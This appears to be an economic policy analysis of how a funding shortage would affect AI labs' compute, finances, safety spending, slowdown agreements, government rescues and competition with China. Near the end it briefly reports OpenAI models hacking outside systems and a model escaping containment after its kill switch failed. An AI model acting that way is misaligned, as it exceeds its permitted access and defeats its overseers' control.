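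Power plant sales more than quadrupled in 2004. Bodington (2004), in *Current Merchant Plant Prices*, counted over 14,350 megawatts sold or about to be sold, at prices from $90 to $790 per kilowatt. Gas plants averaged about $225. At that price, a buyer could profit from a plant that had bankrupted its first owner. The buyer needed to earn only about $26 a year per kilowatt, plus the cost of staff and maintenance, to recover the purchase price over 20 years with a 10% return.

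Duke Energy got one of the lowest prices when it sold eight plants, with a combined capacity of 5,280 megawatts, to KGen for $475 million, or $90 per kilowatt. KGen was owned by a fund that specialized in distressed debt. Three of the plants were efficient enough to run profitably on about 230 days a year. The other five, built for periods of high demand, would have lost money on every day of the previous year at average daily prices. So whether a stranded plant kept running or was mostly idle depended on how much fuel it needed to generate each unit of electricity.

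Utilities and other buyers that could pass losses on to their customers made more than 70% of the purchases but bought only 45% of the capacity. KGen's single purchase accounted for more than a third of the capacity. The bankruptcies continued, and Calpine, the largest merchant producer with 27,000 megawatts, went bankrupt in December 2005 (ENR's *As Independent Merchants Reorganize, Power Market Sees Sparks Fly*).

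Patient buyers could make large profits. Texas Genco's private equity owners made 400% on their investment when they sold it to the power company NRG, according to Euromoney. But Texas Genco also owned coal and nuclear plants, which benefited from expensive gas, so its profit is weak evidence of how gas plants fared. Gas plants took longer to recover. US combined-cycle plants, the efficient kind, ran at roughly 35% of capacity in 2005 and 56% in 2015, after shale drilling had made gas cheap.

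Lenders to a gas plant could wait three years for a better price. A GPU would lose 60% of its value in that time, assuming the five-year life used earlier. Lenders that seize chips therefore have a strong reason to sell or rent them out quickly, even if the likely buyers are short of cash.

### Reusing an AI site

Buildings and grid connections would keep more of their value than chips, but only if someone still wanted to build AI data centers. In *Ricardo Semler on the prisoner's dilemma on data centers* (2026), Semler expects cooling and electrical systems to last seven to 15 years and buildings 30 to 60. Semler thinks old AI halls will be too specialized to use as warehouses and too remote for most other uses. For example, a former AT&T underground communications center in Nebraska was recently listed at $7.95 million.

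The next user is more likely to be another AI company. The 200-megawatt campus can supply about 1,170 of today's racks, but only about 280 of the 600-kilowatt racks that developers have proposed. With those racks, much of the floor would be empty and the cooling would need replacing, but the new owner could still use the whole grid connection.

Suppose the refit costs $1.1 billion, half the original cost of the building. Someone who would otherwise spend $2.6 billion on a new building and power equipment could pay up to $1.5 billion for the existing ones. The buyer might pay more to avoid waiting for electricity. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) calculates the cost of on-site gas power and adds the cost of GPUs that sit idle until the power arrives. Varying the value of an idle GPU between $1 and $4 an hour moves the total by about half in either direction.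 Changing the price of gas moves it by less than 5%.

Companies already plan to reuse sites. In one model, Goldman Sachs assumes that existing sites will provide 15% of the data center space AI needs in 2026 and 30% in 2031.

In a deep glut, nobody would pay extra for speed. Strategy&'s *The gigawatt bubble* (2026) estimates that each idle gigawatt would put up to $12 billion of data center investment and $2 billion of power investment at risk. In its scenario, 50 to 60 gigawatts are stranded worldwide by 2030, which would put up to $720 billion of data center investment at risk. This figure is an upper limit because it ignores the value of later reuse. The scenario also combines high supply with only medium demand, and developers would probably cancel some projects before the gap grew that large.

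### Cheaper compute first, less of it later

Forced sales lower the price of chips, but not necessarily the rent they earn. A struggling owner will already accept any rent above the shutdown price, and selling the chips doesn't add to the supply. Rents fall if there is more computing capacity than customers want. If lenders pull back while demand stays strong, used chips could be cheap even though rents are high, and only companies with the cash to buy them would benefit.

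The savings for those companies could be large. A lab that bought used GPUs for $15,000 each and ran them for three more years would pay about 57 cents an hour per GPU for the hardware and 42 cents to run it, or 99 cents in total. The lab would also need data center space for them.

A glut would help labs that rent GPUs. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year at $3.33 per GPU-hour, enough for about 340,000 GPUs running continuously. If its budget halved but rents fell to $1, it could rent about 570,000. Labs with long contracts at the old prices would benefit much less. Anthropic, for example, has committed to large minimum payments to its cloud suppliers and would have to renegotiate those commitments or wait for them to end.

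The surplus would shrink as old chips wore out and companies stopped ordering new ones. The table starts with 100 units of computing. Companies add 60 units a year if the boom continues. In a bust, they receive 40 units in the first year from orders already placed, then ten a year.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom continues, owners retire a fifth of the stock each year | 140 | 172 | 198 |
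| Bust, owners retire a fifth each year | 120 | 106 | 95 |
| Bust, owners retire only a tenth each year | 130 | 127 | 124 |

Total computing still grows in the first year of the bust. By the third year, it is about half of what it would have been if the boom had continued, or a little over 60% if owners keep old chips longer. The real gap would be wider because the canceled orders would have been for newer, faster chips.

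Power companies made similar cuts in 2002. Mirant reduced its capital spending by $2 billion and delayed a California plant, while Calpine slowed many of its projects, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). If AI companies cut orders for transformers, turbines and chips, suppliers would have less reason to expand their factories, which could cause new shortages when demand recovers. A bust could therefore speed up the surviving labs for a year or two and then slow them down.

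### What resale prices, utilization and buyers would show

Resale prices are most informative when compared with rents. Suppose a GPU rents for $1 an hour, costs 42 cents an hour to run and has three years left. If fully used, it would earn about $5,100 a year after running costs, which is worth roughly $11,600 today to a buyer who wants a 15% annual return. If it sells for about that much, low rents explain the price. If it sells for $5,000, buyers probably lack cash or a place to plug it in.

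This kind of gap can also exist during a boom. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, October 2026) listed A100s for rent at $1.35 an hour or more, which would bring in almost $12,000 a year at full use. Cao and colleagues put the resale price of an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory at $5,800 in March. Advertised rents can be higher than what renters pay. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported a median advertised rent of $3.53 for that newer chip. A buyer would also have to pay for a server. Even so, the gap suggests that space with power is scarcer than old chips.

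Utilization would help distinguish between the possible causes of a fall in resale prices:

| Resale prices | Utilization | Likely cause | Who gets cheaper compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, in line with low rents | Low for new and old chips | Glut | Any lab that can rent |
| Far below what rents justify | High | Scarce credit | Companies with cash |
| Low only for old chips | Low only for old chips | Better new chips | Labs that can use the new chips |

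If utilization were high and rents were low, labs and their customers would be doing more computing for the same money. The extra computing would speed up the race if labs used much of it to develop new models, but less so if they used it to serve customers.

The effect on concentration would depend on who bought the chips and what they did with them. If Meta bought them, it might not rent them out. An investment fund, like KGen's owner in the gas-plant bust, would have no models of its own and would probably rent the chips to whichever lab paid the most. Ownership could then become more concentrated without reducing the number of labs that can get compute. That might not last, because the fund could later sell to a hyperscaler, much as Global Crossing was eventually sold to Level 3.

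## How labs and governments act when capital is short

A lab might race because investors give it money to spend, or because it fears a rival will get ahead. If money is the main cause, a lab that loses funding should slow down. If fear is the main cause, the lab should cut everything else first and keep developing new models as fast as it can. None of the five large US labs has been through a long shortage of capital, so the best evidence is their accounts, their conduct while money was plentiful, and the experience of other companies that ran short.

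### What the labs earn and owe

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, but made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company blamed expensive short-term compute and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. OpenAI had revenue of $10.0 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). That loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay and differs from the cash OpenAI used.

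Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments are closer in size than their results. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives Anthropic's total, most of which is for computing. The OpenAI figure is less certain. It comes from *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026), an article on a small technology site.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
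|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating result per $1 of revenue | 15 cents of profit | $1.09 of loss |
| Commitments | $900.9 billion, to 2045 | $750 billion, to 2030 |

Anthropic has needed investors' money more for future bills than for current ones. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, while it spent only $482 million on equipment. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In November it raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026).

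That makes about $228 billion. Anthropic's commitments come to $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Its other cash costs, such as staff, were roughly $4.4 billion in the third quarter. If those costs and its revenue stayed at their third-quarter level, Anthropic would run out of money around the end of 2030. If revenue permanently fell by half, Anthropic would run out around the middle of 2029. It could therefore survive a credit freeze lasting a year or two, but not a permanent loss of customers.

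OpenAI has much less room, because it expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to Radar Digital. At that rate, the $20 billion it now hopes to raise would last a little over five months. Spread evenly over four years, its commitments would cost about $188 billion a year, while its annualized revenue in October was about $50 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this revenue was $20 billion less than the figure OpenAI had given investors a month before. If revenue grew 50% a quarter, it would match the annual cost of the commitments in less than a year, but at 10% a quarter it would take about three and a half years.

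Google DeepMind and Meta's lab get their money from their parent companies, which don't publish full accounts for them. Both parents spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter, but they could support their labs for years by cutting share buybacks or other projects. SpaceX also has access to capital for its AI division. It raised $85.7 billion in its June share sale and earns money by renting computing power to Anthropic.

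Capital has become scarce for some labs but not others. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows. A month earlier, though, investors had talked of a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion.

### What each lab could cut first

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn. If it stopped half its research to save money, it would still have to pay for most of the chips, because about 70% of its main compute contracts, by value, are non-cancellable, by Tully's calculation. It would do better to keep using the chips or rent them to someone else.

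The contracts could also lead a lab that loses customers to do more research for a year or two, until the contracts end or the lab runs out of cash. Suppose a lab has paid for 100 units of compute and uses 20 to serve customers and 80 for research. If half the customers leave, the lab has 10 spare units, and research may be the best use for them.

Future capacity is easier to cut, but the savings come late. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements are conditional or terminable. Only $4.3 billion of that falls due by September 2027. Anthropic could save far more, and sooner, by ending its SpaceX contracts, which will cost about $37 billion a year at full delivery, but it would lose the computing capacity. It could also buy less short-term compute, which cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter. The company says this compute "currently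 costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

OpenAI would probably also have to cut future capacity first, because it has promised far more than its current revenue can pay for. Alphabet could give DeepMind the chips it now rents to cloud customers, or rent DeepMind's chips to those customers if it needed the income. Meta has no cloud business to shrink, so its lab competes for money with advertising and other projects. SpaceX has already rented out an entire data center to a rival, which brought in cash without slowing the industry.

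Cutting safety work would save little in the short term if the work consists mainly of people and audits. An outside team of 100 evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, less than half of OpenAI's operating loss for one day. Safety research that needs many chips is more exposed to cuts. If a lab spends $50 billion a year on compute and uses 5% of it for safety, cutting that use would save up to $2.5 billion a year. Published accounts don't separate this spending from other research, so outsiders might not notice a cut.

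### How companies have behaved under strain

Two smaller AI developers ran into trouble in 2024. Inflection AI had raised $1.3 billion the previous year to compete at the frontier. It left that race when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Stability AI, which makes image generators, cut about a tenth of its staff. New investors rescued it after suppliers agreed to forgive roughly $100 million of debt, according to The Information. A larger lab could plausibly leave the race or survive through debt forgiveness too, although a cloud company could not easily forgive tens of billions of dollars.

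Larger technology companies have protected their infrastructure spending. Meta laid off about 21,000 people in 2022 and 2023 after its share price collapsed, but its capital spending fell only 12% in 2023.

Twitter is the clearest case of a technology company cutting safety staff under financial strain. Elon Musk bought it in 2022 with about $13 billion of debt. Australia's online safety regulator later found that the number of engineers working on trust and safety had fallen from 279 to 55. Debt was not the only reason, because Musk also wanted looser moderation. Moderating a social network is also different from testing an AI model.

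There is no comparable evidence that a frontier lab has cut safety work because it ran short of money. OpenAI's best-documented concession to its finances is advertising, which it introduced in ChatGPT in February 2026 even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called ads a "last resort". By August, ads were bringing in about $1 billion a year, roughly 2% of OpenAI's annualized revenue in October.

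Some retreats from caution happened when money was plentiful. In its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. *Two Anthropics* reports that investors gave it $30 billion that same month. Anthropic could have afforded a pause, so fear of losing its position explains the decision better than a shortage of money does. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as accepting outside evaluators inside the lab but refusing to slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

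OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The warnings came well before OpenAI's fundraising trouble in October, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain why executives dismissed them. In September Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at the time, and it may also have had financial reasons for waiting.

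These cases suggest that rivalry is enough to keep labs racing when they have money, but they are weaker evidence about what labs would do if money were short. Abundant capital can also strengthen rivalry, since investors who buy shares at a high price expect the company to keep growing.

### Whether a shortage makes agreement easier

Support for slowing down grew while capital was still easy to get. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares. Three days later its research institute urged the world to keep the option of slowing or pausing frontier development (*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*). In July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

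Amodei called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. In November he set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Labs would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and admit evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A lab that is losing money can less easily afford a wait like this. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was about $3.6 billion a month in the third quarter. If the rule delayed a new product by three months, OpenAI would lose about $11 billion while it waited, roughly what it had secured in its latest funding round. Anthropic would need to find other work for up to $4.9 billion of research computing. Both figures are upper limits on the extra cost, because labs could keep serving customers and doing other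 research.

A lab would lose less business under a shared rule than by waiting alone, because its customers could not move to a rival's newer model. The rule might also save labs money, because firms in the simple contest described earlier earn more if they all spend less. A lab short of cash would have a strong reason to want the rule, but it would also gain more by breaking it if one successful release could bring investors back.

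The higher profit can also make a slowdown look like a cartel. On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. A shortage of capital could make the legal problem worse, because a court would find it harder to tell whether the labs slowed down for safety or to save money. If Congress required the slowdown, the labs would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement.

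The White House chose voluntary commitments instead. On September 29 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
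- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. It has no stated penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). It also sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Audits could still catch a dangerous model, and even a struggling lab could afford them. But a lab under financial strain could ignore an unwelcome finding without the public knowing.

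Labs can stop training without an agreement when they are alarmed enough. TechSpot reported in September that OpenAI had paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. The pause followed a specific incident and doesn't show that OpenAI would accept a lasting limit while its rivals kept working.

### Whether a government would rescue a lab

OpenAI has already sought public support. In October 2025 it asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment. It also proposed grants, loans and guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. In November its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to borrow for chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, and Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

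David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that other companies would replace any frontier lab that failed. That argument is reasonable if one lab fails for reasons of its own, but much weaker if several fail together or if a lab's collapse threatens lenders and utilities. The administration had taken a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, so it does not object to owning part of a technology company it considers important.

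Each form of rescue would help different companies:

| Form of support | Who gains first | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Loans or guarantees for data centers | Owners and lenders | Keeps capacity growing, though the tenant may still fail |
| Government purchases of AI services | Labs with government contracts | Replaces lost revenue and may favor a few labs |
| An equity stake in a lab | The lab and its creditors | Keeps the lab in the race and gives officials influence over it |
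| Buying or leasing idle chips | Owners of the chips | Could spread compute to universities and smaller companies |

A loan guarantee can cost the government a lot even if the government pays nothing at first. If it guaranteed $10 billion of neocloud debt and the interest rate fell from 15% to 7%, the borrower would initially save $800 million a year. If the chance of default were 38%, the lower of the two estimates for CoreWeave, and lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, the expected cost to the government would be about $2.3 billion. Labs and neoclouds that expected such help would also have less reason to limit their commitments now.

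A government could use a rescue to slow the race by making longer testing or a cap on research a condition of the money. There is precedent for tough conditions in the 2009 rescue of General Motors, when the Obama administration forced out the company's chief executive. The Trump administration seems unlikely to use a rescue to slow AI development. According to Basu, Trump has promised not to "stifle" AI and treats American dominance in it as central to his legacy. Support might also depend on politics, since Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman to Trump's movement.

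### Chinese labs and the gap with the United States

Chinese labs have raised far less from public investors. Two of the best known, Zhipu and MiniMax, raised about $560 million and $620 million by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic's share sale in November raised nearly 70 times their combined total. Among other Chinese labs, DeepSeek grew on money from its founder's hedge fund, and Alibaba funds its models from its other businesses. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend about $53 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, an average of nearly $18 billion a year. The five US hyperscalers are spending about 45 times that yearly average in 2026.

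The Chinese state also supplies capital. The third phase of its chip investment fund, set up in 2024, has about $47 billion, mostly for the semiconductor industry rather than AI labs. State banks and local governments can keep lending when private investors pull back, but they can't quickly replace the advanced chips that US export controls block. Chinese labs are therefore more exposed to a shortage of chips than to a loss of US capital.

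A reversal in US investment would narrow the compute gap with China slowly. At the end of 2025 the five hyperscalers owned about 14 times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined. If the hyperscalers' total stopped growing and the Chinese total doubled every year, China would need nearly four years to catch up. In most reversals the US total would keep growing for at least the first year, because suppliers would still be delivering earlier orders.

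The gap in models could close faster. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed models by about four months. If US progress slowed by half and Chinese progress didn't, Chinese labs would catch up in about eight months. But they benefit from American research and from using American models, so they would probably slow down too as they approached the frontier.

A fall in investment caused by weak demand would hit both the US and China, since Chinese labs also need customers and many of them charge very low prices. A fall caused by high US interest rates would hurt American borrowers more. If there were a glut of chips, Chinese companies might also rent them cheaply in other countries, unless US rules prevented it.

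Fear of China could offset any easing of the race caused by scarce money. If the US government saw China catching up, it would be more likely to support its labs and less likely to slow them down. Cooperation already looks difficult. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

### What labs' conduct would show

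After a funding cut, the most useful comparison would be between labs that lost funding and labs that didn't. If OpenAI slowed down while Google and Anthropic kept their usual pace, the cut would have weakened one competitor without reducing the pressure to race. If the well-funded labs also took longer to test their models, fear of rivals would probably have eased.

| View | Conduct that would support it |
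|---|---|
| Capacity has been overbuilt | Labs pay to leave contracts, and they rent out spare compute but find few takers |
| Demand will use what is built | Labs postpone new sites but keep buying short-term compute to serve customers |
| Less money would slow the race | All the labs, including rich ones, leave more time between models and test for longer |
| Less money would leave compute in fewer hands | Weaker labs sell chips or lose staff to Alphabet, Meta and other well-funded rivals |

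A lab could release fewer models while keeping its strongest one for internal research, so fewer releases alone would not show that its research had slowed. Outside evaluators could check how much compute each lab uses for research and for safety. If a lab short of capital cut products, hiring and future sites but protected its research compute, that would be strong evidence that fear of rivals influences its decisions more than available money does.
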